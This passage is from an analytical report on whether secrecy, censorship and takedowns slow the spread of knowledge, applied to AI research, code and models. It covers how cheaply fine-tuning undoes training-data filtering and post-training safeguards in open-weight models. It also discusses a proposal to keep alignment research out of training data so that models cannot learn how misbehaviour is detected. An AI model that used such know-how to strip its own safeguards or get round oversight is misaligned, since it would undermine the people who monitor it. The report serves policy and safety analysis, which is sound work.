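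Gross also tested whether the orders kept the inventions secret. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, and traced them through the text of other patents and Google's scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from public ones. Then use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such jump in the books. This suggests that the orders kept new technology out of print for as long as they lasted.

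Keeping information out of print does not guarantee keeping it from an enemy. Soviet spies obtained designs for the atomic bomb, the best-guarded American secret of the war, and counting words in books would not have revealed the theft. Gross left the bomb project's patents out of his analysis because they stayed secret much longer. Much of the wartime work was also under military classification, so the patent orders cannot fully explain why it stayed out of print.

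Longer secrecy led to less later invention. Among patents from applicants without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were hidden for less time than those filed in 1940 and were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation, relative to public patents of the same age. Most of the difference came from inventions that others would have filed three or four years later, and it faded after that. Gross concluded that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but had not caused the original ideas to be permanently forgotten.

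He found no such loss for inventions by government research contractors. Those firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and other trusted people, and the government was a customer for it.

Firms without those advantages shifted their patenting away from the affected technologies. The larger the share of a firm's wartime applications that became secret, the more likely it was to stop patenting in that technology. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small firms. In the one case Gross could check, secrecy also kept products off the market. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

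The evidence for these harms comes from patent records, which have gaps. The Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, so any invention that built on a secret one before then is missing. A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing without disclosing it, although Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. The records also don't show what Germany or Japan would have done with the information, so they cannot settle whether the protection outweighed the harms.

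### Who gets round a barrier

An inventor under a secrecy order risked prison for disclosing the invention. Most internet restrictions are far milder and only make information harder to reach. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, that such obstacles have a large effect because most internet users are impatient.

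If so, friction should work best on people with little interest in the material, and an experiment in Beijing supports this. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave some university students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months, along with a control group with only the ordinary censored internet. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the work, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives the number of students as 1,400 and the dates as 2015 to 2017. Chen and Yang assigned the students at random, so the groups should not have differed systematically in curiosity or politics at the start.

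Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. When Chen and Yang also encouraged some of them to read it for a time, they did, and they kept reading after the encouragement stopped. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, these students became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China. They passed on only a little of what they learned to other students. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens had free access.

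The students' indifference may have come partly from habit, since they had lived for years without the blocked sites. The experiment tested the removal of an old barrier, and people might react quite differently to a new one. Beijing students are also hardly typical of Chinese internet users.

In late September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people in China used. Hobbs and Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that the block increased the number of people in China who reached Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked years before.

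Lantern, which makes software for evading internet blocks, gives the main figures in a digest of their paper. Before the block, only about 0.026% of Chinese internet users were on Twitter, so the older barrier had been working very well. After it, 53% of previously active Instagram users in China kept using the service, and the number of new Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in one day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* described a discussion forum where, at one point, users posted several new VPN tutorials every minute.

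A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to every other blocked site, which Hobbs and Roberts call the gateway effect. The newcomers to Twitter were not dissidents, and according to Lantern, about 80% of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport. But within two days they were discussing politics in Hong Kong about as often as established Chinese users.

The block covered the whole country, so Hobbs and Roberts had no unaffected group inside it and relied largely on comparisons with trends before the block. The protests themselves may have sent some people looking for uncensored reports, though the newcomers' interest in sport and celebrities suggests that most came for other reasons. People can also start evading censorship when no barrier has changed. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs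 and colleagues, 2022) found that people in China looked for news of the COVID-19 crisis outside the censored internet and then came across unrelated political material.

The gateway effect differs from the Streisand effect because Instagram's users wanted Instagram before anyone tried to hide it. Roberts thinks that visible censorship can also produce the Streisand effect. Famous cases such as *Spycatcher* can't show how often this happens, because people don't hear about the suppressions that succeed.

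The students in Beijing and the Instagram users behaved so differently mainly because they wanted different things. The students could get past the firewall but had little reason to. The Instagram users wanted to get back to an app they already used, and could download a VPN from the app store within minutes. The Open Technology Fund, which finances tools against censorship, points out that these users could have installed a VPN at any time before the block, but did so only after it. Censorship therefore works best if it starts before people form a habit, and if few of them know what is being blocked. Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be strongest when censorship is sudden and blunt.

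Even so, the block worked on 47% of the people it affected. They had used Instagram regularly and could have found a VPN as easily as everyone else, but apparently did not bother.

### Developers without ChatGPT

Programmers are probably harder to cut off from information than most people, since most know how to set up a VPN. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the daily output of Italian developers on GitHub with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for evading blocks also rose in Italy, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that conceals a user's location.

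That first estimate did not hold up in a later version of the work, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) analysed more than 36,000 users and found that the ban's effect depended on experience. Less experienced developers in Italy briefly wrote more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been losing time to the chatbot's mistakes, but the data cannot confirm this. The later version is safer to rely on, and it gives no reason to think that the ban halved anyone's output for long.

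Public code on GitHub also shows only part of a developer's work. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied open-source developers during the same ban and treated writing code, sharing knowledge and learning new skills as separate outcomes. A programmer could keep writing code for a few weeks while knowledge sharing and learning suffered.

Italy's ban is the case most closely related to AI, but it only blocked a product. Italian developers could still read papers about language models and download open models. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so few people had built their work around it. Some of the Italians in the data still used it through a VPN, so the comparison measures the effect of the ban and probably understates the effect of losing the tool entirely.

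### How far this carries over to AI

The wartime losses came from losing access to new research. Scientists kept citing foreign papers from before 1914 because they already had copies. Copies of published AI methods, courses and open-weight models are far more widespread, so the evidence gives little reason to expect that taking them down would slow researchers much. A ban on publishing new results would be more like the wartime cutoff.

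The formula for how long the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty would last gives a rough idea of what such a ban might achieve. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, the limits would last 4.2 years. If cutting researchers off from new work slowed this progress by a third, in line with the biochemists' loss of papers, the annual factor would fall to about 2.1 and the limits would last 6.3 years. They would last 5.0 years if only half of all progress slowed because the other half came from work inside companies that did not depend on outside publications. Neither of these longer figures is a forecast, because papers are a crude measure of progress and the biochemists lost their conferences and foreign colleagues along with their journals.

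A modern ban would also leak faster, because one copy of a file can reach every laboratory in the world within a day, while a journal smuggled in 1917 reached one library. Iaria and colleagues observe that the best research is now easy to access but hard to recognise among millions of papers. Censors would have the same difficulty, since the most valuable 1% of papers in the wartime data are those that later scientists cited most, which nobody could have known in advance. A government that wanted to hold back the next advance as important as the transformer would have to restrict a great deal of ordinary work too, or accept that it would probably miss it.

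Since the hard part is recognizing useful research, making new papers less visible might slow some people down even if every paper stayed online. But it would mostly affect people like students and researchers at small universities, who have few people to ask, rather than staff at the leading AI companies, who matter more to anyone worried about superintelligence. Google's disappearance mattered least to inventors with large networks of collaborators, and staff at those companies have some of the best networks in the field.

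Large firms and government contractors similarly came through secrecy orders fairly well, while small firms without contracts left the affected fields. Frontier AI companies resemble the contractors. They have money, many colleagues who can share results internally, and their own uses for what they discover. They already keep much of their research private, so a publication ban would take less from the public than the wartime orders did. It could still slow the companies somewhat, since each would lose whatever its rivals and the universities now publish. The scientists of 1914 suffered from being cut off even though they belonged to large and capable national communities.

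The Patent Office also had an advantage that no AI regulator has. Inventors who wanted a patent brought their work to the office before publishing it, so the office could keep the application secret. Most AI researchers have no comparable reason to show a government their papers first, and they can post them online the day they finish them.

A sudden block would work worst on services that developers use every day. GitHub and Hugging Face have millions of regular users with more technical skill than the average Instagram user. Cutting them off would give them the same reason to install a VPN or find a substitute, as developers in mainland China did when they lost access to Hugging Face. A block might still deter beginners, but they contribute the least to frontier research.

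Delisting a guide to making sexual deepfakes is more promising, because hardly anyone visits one out of habit, and the indifference of the students in Beijing suggests that many casual searchers would not look further. The Beijing results do not cover someone who has already decided to humiliate a classmate, because he is not indifferent. They do suggest that a nudge matters, since a temporary one had lasting effects on what students read. A link from a friend or a news story naming the site could provide such a nudge, so search companies have a reason to delist these guides without publicising their addresses.

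A barrier that helps against one danger can be useless against another. The Instagram block stopped 47% of Instagram's users. If friction stopped the same share of people who would have made deepfakes, there would be far fewer victims. But if it stopped that share of the groups able to build a dangerous AI system, the rest could still build one.

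## Tests of whether AI models can replace the removed material

The scientists who lost their foreign journals in 1914 had nothing else that could explain the missing papers, but a programmer who loses a tutorial today can ask a language model to explain the method, answer follow-up questions and write the code. Developers train these models on a large share of the public web, which usually includes many versions of any popular lesson, and deleting one page later doesn't change an existing model.

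A company can make its hosted model refuse to teach a subject, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them however they like. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Downloaded copies also can't be recalled, so each one can still teach the subject even if the developer deletes the original file.

### Questions that moved from forums to chatbots

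Programmers began replacing public sources with chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) measured the change on Stack Overflow, the leading question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared its activity with that of similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and of mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Activity fell significantly on Stack Overflow relative to these sites. In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, they estimated the fall at about 25% within six months.

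The fall shows that many people preferred the chatbot, though they may have learned less from it than from the forum. It doesn't show what would happen if the forum disappeared, because models learn programming partly from forums. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the move to private conversations will leave less public text for training future models.

They also infer that models replace Stack Overflow best for programming languages with plenty of training data. If the same is true of AI methods, a model is a good substitute for a beginner's guide that resembles many others, but a poor one for a method that appears in a single obscure paper. It can't replace a paper published after its training ended unless the user supplies the text. Like the pre-war journals that scientists kept citing after 1914, a downloaded model remains useful but doesn't provide new research.

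### Rebuilding code from a paper

Removing a repository takes away working code but usually leaves the paper that describes the method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether AI agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files on their own, could recreate such code. The agents were given 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference and barred from using the original code. For each paper, the agent had to write a program that repeated the experiments, and the testers ran it on a fresh machine.

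The original researchers helped write the marking scheme, which splits the 20 tasks into 8,316 small requirements. These cover whether the code looks correct, whether it runs, and whether the results match the paper. Another model marked the work, and its marks agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

In April 2025 the best agent in the main test, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, but 24.4% when the testers stopped it from finishing early. These scores include partial credit, so 21.0% does not mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers.

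On three papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead for the first few hours, but its score hardly improved after the first hour. It was also better at writing plausible code than at making the code work. On an easier version of the test, which checks only the code itself, o1 scored 43.4%.

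Those models are now old, and a newer test gives a better idea of how much withheld code matters. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from a 2025 conference and asked them to reproduce one main result from each. It sorted the papers by what the original researchers had released.

| What the researchers released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
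| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 33 | 15% |

Withholding code therefore seems to hinder agents. But the three groups contain different papers, and researchers who release their code may also describe their methods more clearly, so the missing code may not explain the whole difference. The agents failed on most papers even when they had everything they needed.

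The 15% probably understates what AI could do in 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and one from Meta, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent tried each paper only once, and the average failed attempt used 29% of its computing allowance. They also cite a human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code. The papers and time limits differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a patient person can often rebuild what a repository contained.

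Older work is easier for a model to replicate. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports that agents passed the study's own checks in all twelve attempts to replicate four papers published between 2016 and 2023. The agents had to record and check evidence for each result. Several of the methods are well known, so the models had probably learned from public code for them. This makes the result less impressive as a test of reasoning, but it is quite relevant to takedowns because a model may retain much of what a deleted repository contained. Replication is easier still when the model can work from the original program, as in the AI-assisted rewrite of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

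Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that an agent can do frontier research. The agents knew which result to aim for, and someone else had already shown that the method worked. A researcher trying to invent the next transformer has neither advantage. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but decide themselves which results to trust. Agents that can rebuild published work therefore weaken a ban on sharing code much more than a ban on publishing new ideas.

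### Removing knowledge from a model

If models can replace tutorials, developers can try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the models by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

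The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a more selective version used a second program to keep harmless documents that contained these terms, and removed only 4.96% of documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they could not compare a list of possible answers. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The gap in their knowledge persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Less than a tenth as much further training was enough to defeat safeguards that developers add after the main training.

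That is still very little training, about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to build each model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of a run of that length at under $100. They say this is enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a gap remained afterwards. Either way, money would not be the main obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues point out, however, that an attacker also needs suitable text and some technical skill. A filter is therefore more useful for subjects on which little text is public.

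O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard blocked many of those answers, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. They note that someone who can find the passage with a search tool may not need the model much. Filtering and search delisting can thus support each other, since filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model and delisting makes the passage harder to find.

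Some later results make filtering look more effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used it to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that it worked better on larger models. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of 30.

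Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences had a larger effect on larger models. But they could undo even the most durable of these effects for about $80. This took at most 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 1/400 of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A government that relied on filtering therefore could not count on limits on large training runs to prevent this.

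It is less clear whether filtering becomes easier or harder to undo as models grow. Larger models needed a smaller share of the original training to restore the knowledge in Rathi and Radford's medical tests, but a larger share in the protein tests. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives a reason to expect the share to fall, which is that a model partly learns a missing skill from the rest of its training data.

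In one experiment, they trained chess models only on games in which nobody gave check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training. The restricted models had learned a good deal about answering checks without seeing any in training, although the smallest still gave much of its probability to illegal moves.

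In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for replies to check in chess and then restored it. The most advanced models needed less than 1% of the data a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3–7.5% counting a warm-up phase. The further a model had progressed on everything else, the less data it needed. They conclude that filtering delays a capability and that the delay becomes easier to reverse as models improve.

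Developers may be able to do better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training their models. In a model with one billion weights, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering. If that held for the biology models, the cost of restoring their knowledge would rise from under $100 to at most about $2,000, which would discourage casual misuse but not an organised group.

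### Whether a filter could remove machine learning

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes filtering out AI research, mainly to stop future systems from learning how they work and how people detect misbehaviour. The simplest version would exclude the main alignment research forums and machine learning papers on arXiv. The proposal argues that this could make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability.

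Hiding only particular safety techniques might do little damage to a model's other abilities. Anthropic filtered harmful content from a model's training data and found no significant drop in its general knowledge, programming or prose. But it also notes that generic scientific knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses, and it leaves open how well a filter can separate the two.

Separating the text to remove from the text to keep would be much harder for machine learning than for dangerous biology. Text about enhancing a pathogen tends to contain words that are rare elsewhere, but text about training a neural network contains loops, matrices, derivatives and probabilities, which also appear in ordinary programming and mathematics. A list of suspect terms broad enough to catch most machine learning text would also remove a great deal of material that coding assistants need, and companies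 earn much of their income from these assistants.

Removing only the papers would leave the textbooks, public code and forum answers that cover the same methods. It would also leave the underlying mathematics, from which a capable model might recover much of the rest. Marosi and Antal got a similar result with the programming language Rust. They removed nearly all documents about Rust from the training text of a model with 7 billion weights, and the model later regained the language with far less training than a new model would need. A model that can already program in other languages has most of what it needs for Rust. Nobody has run the same test on machine learning as a whole, but machine learning overlaps with other subjects at least as much as Rust does.

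A filter would also have to cover every capable open-weight model. Unfiltered models are already on people's computers, and a developer that left machine learning out of a new model's training data would offer customers a worse product than its rivals do.

### How long a restriction on hosted models would last

A government could instead order companies to stop their hosted chatbots from teaching certain subjects. A determined learner could immediately get around the order by using an open-weight model for any subject that current ones already explain well, including the contents of an ordinary AI course.

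The order would matter more for skills that only the newest closed models have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a government restricted a skill as soon as a closed model acquired it, people could expect to download a model of similar overall ability about four months later. They might need expensive hardware to run it at first, but an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

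The four-month lag is an average across many tests, and it may be longer for a particular skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If so, the general lag would be closer to seven or eight months.

A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair something. Software companies often can, but open-weight models are starting to reduce that advantage too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could use security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model could derive the attacks from the fixes, so nobody had to publish them.

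General AI knowledge needs no repair, so the delay would achieve little unless the government also stopped new open-weight releases. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which a US order would not bind. An order limited to hosted models would, like delisting, mainly deter casual users, such as a teenager who asks a popular chatbot how to make a sexual deepfake and doesn't know how to run a model at home.

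## Case reports of AI code and models withheld or taken down

Tests in which an AI agent rebuilds a paper's code show that missing code can be replaced. How soon that happens in practice depends on who wants it and what they will do to get it. Since 2019, developers and hosts have withheld or removed several AI programs and models that many people wanted, and copies or substitutes usually appeared within days or months.

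### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The company published a paper on the method and released a version less than a tenth the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It planned to release larger versions in stages so that researchers would have time to study detection and OpenAI could watch for misuse.

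OpenAI had collected its training text from web pages that Reddit users linked to, so outsiders could assemble a similar dataset. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He doubted that GPT-2 itself was dangerous, but wanted developers to get into the habit of taking such warnings seriously. His model also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

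In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released a full-size replica of OpenAI's GPT-2 that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full-size original in November.

The restriction lasted about six months and ended with a single release, by Gokaslan and Cohen. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a full-size model before Gokaslan and Cohen did. The groups cooperated more than a sceptic would have predicted.

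By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, but more likely criminals had little use for the model, since no wave of GPT-2 fakes followed the full release either. The delay did give researchers some time to build detectors. It also gave GPT-2 a lot of publicity as the model that was too dangerous to release, which probably attracted some of the people who rebuilt it.

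### LLaMA

Meta restricted access to LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights that it announced in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. Meta said it chose this arrangement to prevent misuse.

About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets users download a file directly from one another's computers, so no single host can remove it. Meta sent takedown notices to the companies it could reach. GitHub disabled llama-dl, a project that contained a short script for downloading the weights but not the weights themselves. The torrent kept working, and at least one converted copy stayed on Hugging Face for months.

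Within two weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had a small LLaMA model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 retraining one to follow instructions. The Stanford group could presumably have got the weights from Meta without the leak, but most hobbyists could not.

Meta's licence had more effect than its takedown notices. Companies could not safely build commercial products on the leaked weights, which gave researchers at Berkeley a reason to train OpenLLaMA, a substitute with the same design and a permissive licence. They had released versions with 7 and 13 billion weights by June. In July Meta released a stronger successor, Llama 2, for commercial use, so even people who obeyed the restriction on the original waited less than five months for a better model.

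### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the user's computer and connects to a model on Anthropic's servers. It gathers the instructions and files the model needs, runs the commands the model outputs, and returns the results so the model can generate its next step. Programmers call this kind of software a harness. Anthropic distributes it in a compressed form that is hard to read.

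On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the readable original. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the mistake to a missing rule that would have kept such files out of the package. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* reports that the archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. It contained no model weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude without Anthropic.

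A post on X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views, and developers copied the code across GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a copyright notice. It wanted to keep competitors from cloning the tool's features, according to a Wall Street Journal report listed in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic is racing to contain the fallout*. Anthropic did not argue that the code was dangerous, but a takedown for safety reasons would involve the same hosts and kinds of copies.

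GitHub stopped disabling forks automatically in 2014 (*A Better DMCA Process*, 2014). But for a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* lets the copyright owner review a representative number of forks and swear that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the parent. GitHub may then disable the whole network without investigating the forks itself.

Anthropic claimed in its notice that most of the forks infringed, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). These included forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which Anthropic had invited people to copy. One developer, Daniel San, received a notice about a fork that held only examples, documentation and "skills", which are files of instructions for the assistant. Another developer, known as Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill.

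Within hours, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the repositories listed in its notice and restore the rest. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the wider removal was unintentional, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

Accounts of how much leaked code GitHub removed differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic had more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" removed. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, refers to 8,100 separate notices, as does heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. That many in one day would be extraordinary, since GitHub processed 2,661 notices in all of 2025, according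 to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

The notices and retractions that GitHub publishes explain the confusion. The figure of 8,100 is the size of the network that GitHub disabled in response to Anthropic's claim. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* gives the reduced total as one repository and 96 forks. Anthropic therefore stood by its claim for 97 repositories, about 1.2% of the disabled network. Some of the other 8,000 may also have held leaked code, because people were copying it too quickly for any list to stay current. The exact number of repositories with leaked code is unknown, but nothing in the notice or the retraction supports a figure near 8,000.

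Claude Code's source had also leaked about a year earlier, and outside developers had reverse-engineered parts of the program. Anthropic used the same process then, on a smaller scale. In March 2025 GitHub disabled a network of 438 repositories after a notice from Anthropic. It disabled another network of 15 after a second notice, in which Anthropic identified all the forks it knew of.

#### What the takedown achieved

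The takedown made the original files harder to find, but it also pushed some people towards less reliable sources. PiunikaWeb reported that suspicious software packages soon appeared, aimed at developers trying to assemble the leaked program. Large companies had a legal reason to avoid the code, since Anthropic could sue any rival that put it in a product.

But Anthropic's competitors mainly wanted to know how the tool worked, and their engineers could learn that by reading the files before GitHub removed them. Axios described the leak as a free education in building a coding agent. The files also revealed dozens of unreleased features that seemed finished. A competitor that read about them could plan around them even if it didn't keep a copy of the files.

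If Anthropic had not corrected its mistake quickly, thousands of people with legitimate forks could have lost their projects for two weeks over code they had never seen. Under GitHub's policy, a user who thinks a removal is wrong can send a counter notice. The copyright owner then has 10 to 14 days to sue, and GitHub restores the repository if the owner does not.

GitHub is much more cautious when a company alleges that a project breaks a technical lock, such as copy protection, on a copyrighted work. Legal and technical experts review the claim, GitHub tries to contact the developer before removing anything, and it leaves the project up if it can't tell whether the claim is valid. A similar review of code that an official considers dangerous would prevent most mistakes like Anthropic's. But it would take days or weeks, and the Claude Code files had spread within hours.

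A safety regulator could not rely on DMCA notices as Anthropic did, because GitHub accepts them only for copyright complaints from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. Most researchers who publish AI code license it for anyone to copy, so even an author who later regretted publishing would usually have no claim against people who copied it. The regulator would need a separate law or the host's cooperation.

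#### Rewrites of the leaked code

While Anthropic was removing copies, Sigrid Jin, a Korean student, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight, and published the result as Claw-Code. Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků*, a Czech report on the leak, states that its repository gained 50,000 stars in two hours and that developers were also working on a version in Rust.

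Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that users forked Claw-Code almost 100,000 times, but Jenkins reports 100,000 bookmarks, which is more plausible. Neither figure measures how well the rewrite worked. Its first version covered only the core of a half-million-line program, and some of the rewrite's popularity surely came from the story behind it.

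A rewrite like this protects its author best if the author never saw the original. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one group studies a program and describes what it does, and a second group writes new code from that description alone. The American software company Altai did something similar in 1989, after it discovered that a competitor's former employee had copied the competitor's code into one of Altai's products. Altai gave the rewrite to programmers who had not worked on the old version and did not let them see the copied code. The work took about six months, and the courts later found that the new version did not infringe.

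Jin did the work in one night, but without that separation. Claw-Code's documentation describes the leak as part of the project's background. Jenkins thinks the rewrite may count as a derivative work, a new version of someone else's work that needs the owner's permission. When she wrote, a month after the leak, nobody had tested this in court and Claw-Code was still online.

Anthropic's own copyright claim might also be complicated. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and US copyright law does not protect work produced entirely by AI. Anthropic would probably have to show how much its engineers had contributed. Suing over Claw-Code could therefore put Anthropic's copyright in the original at risk, which may be one reason to leave the rewrite alone.

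PiunikaWeb describes one rewrite, which it calls OpenCode, that worked with models from several companies. Such a program was more useful than a copy of the leak to people who disliked paying Anthropic.

A law that banned what a program does, and not just copying its text, would also cover rewrites. It would be much harder to enforce, because a host can find copies of a file automatically, but someone has to study a rewrite in another language to decide whether it does the same thing. When an AI tool can produce a new version overnight, people can easily write replacements faster than others can review them.

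### DeepNude and its copies

Sexual deepfake tools are a better test of whether removal works as a safety measure, because people remove them to prevent a specific harm. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, a desktop program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The news site Motherboard reported on it a few days later. The programmer withdrew it the next day and conceded that too many people were likely to misuse it.

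Buyers already had DeepNude, and versions of its code soon appeared on GitHub. By early July GitHub was removing them under its rule against sexually obscene material, but people kept trading copies elsewhere. In October 2020 Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, reported on a bot in the messaging app Telegram that appeared to use a version of the program. By July 2020, the bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

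The bot made the abuse easier than it had been before the removal. The original program had to run on the user's own computer, but a Telegram user only had to send a photograph. Someone with technical skill had kept a copy and turned it into a service that others could use without it. Removing code from GitHub would do little to stop the service unless Telegram also acted against it.

In 2024 GitHub adopted a rule barring projects designed or promoted for making nonconsensual intimate imagery. The rule depends on a project's purpose, so a general image tool with legitimate uses can stay. In January 2025 WIRED still found more than a dozen projects on GitHub with links to deepfake pornography, including copies of code that GitHub had already disabled. GitHub relies heavily on user reports, and users are unlikely to report a copy with a harmless name.

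The removals may still have deterred some people. If GitHub had left everything in place, a search there for DeepNude in 2020 would have turned up much more, and it is unknown how many people gave up at that point. The Telegram figures show how many women the remaining users harmed, not how many people gave up.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Newer image tools let people make a model of one particular person. Civitai is a site where users share image models and small add-on files that teach a model to draw a style, object or face. For several years it allowed add-ons that depicted real people but banned using them to make sexual images. Many users made such images anyway after downloading the files.

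*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured this supply on Civitai and Hugging Face. The study found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models, and some were private individuals with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A user could make such a model in 15 minutes with about 20 photographs and a good consumer graphics card.

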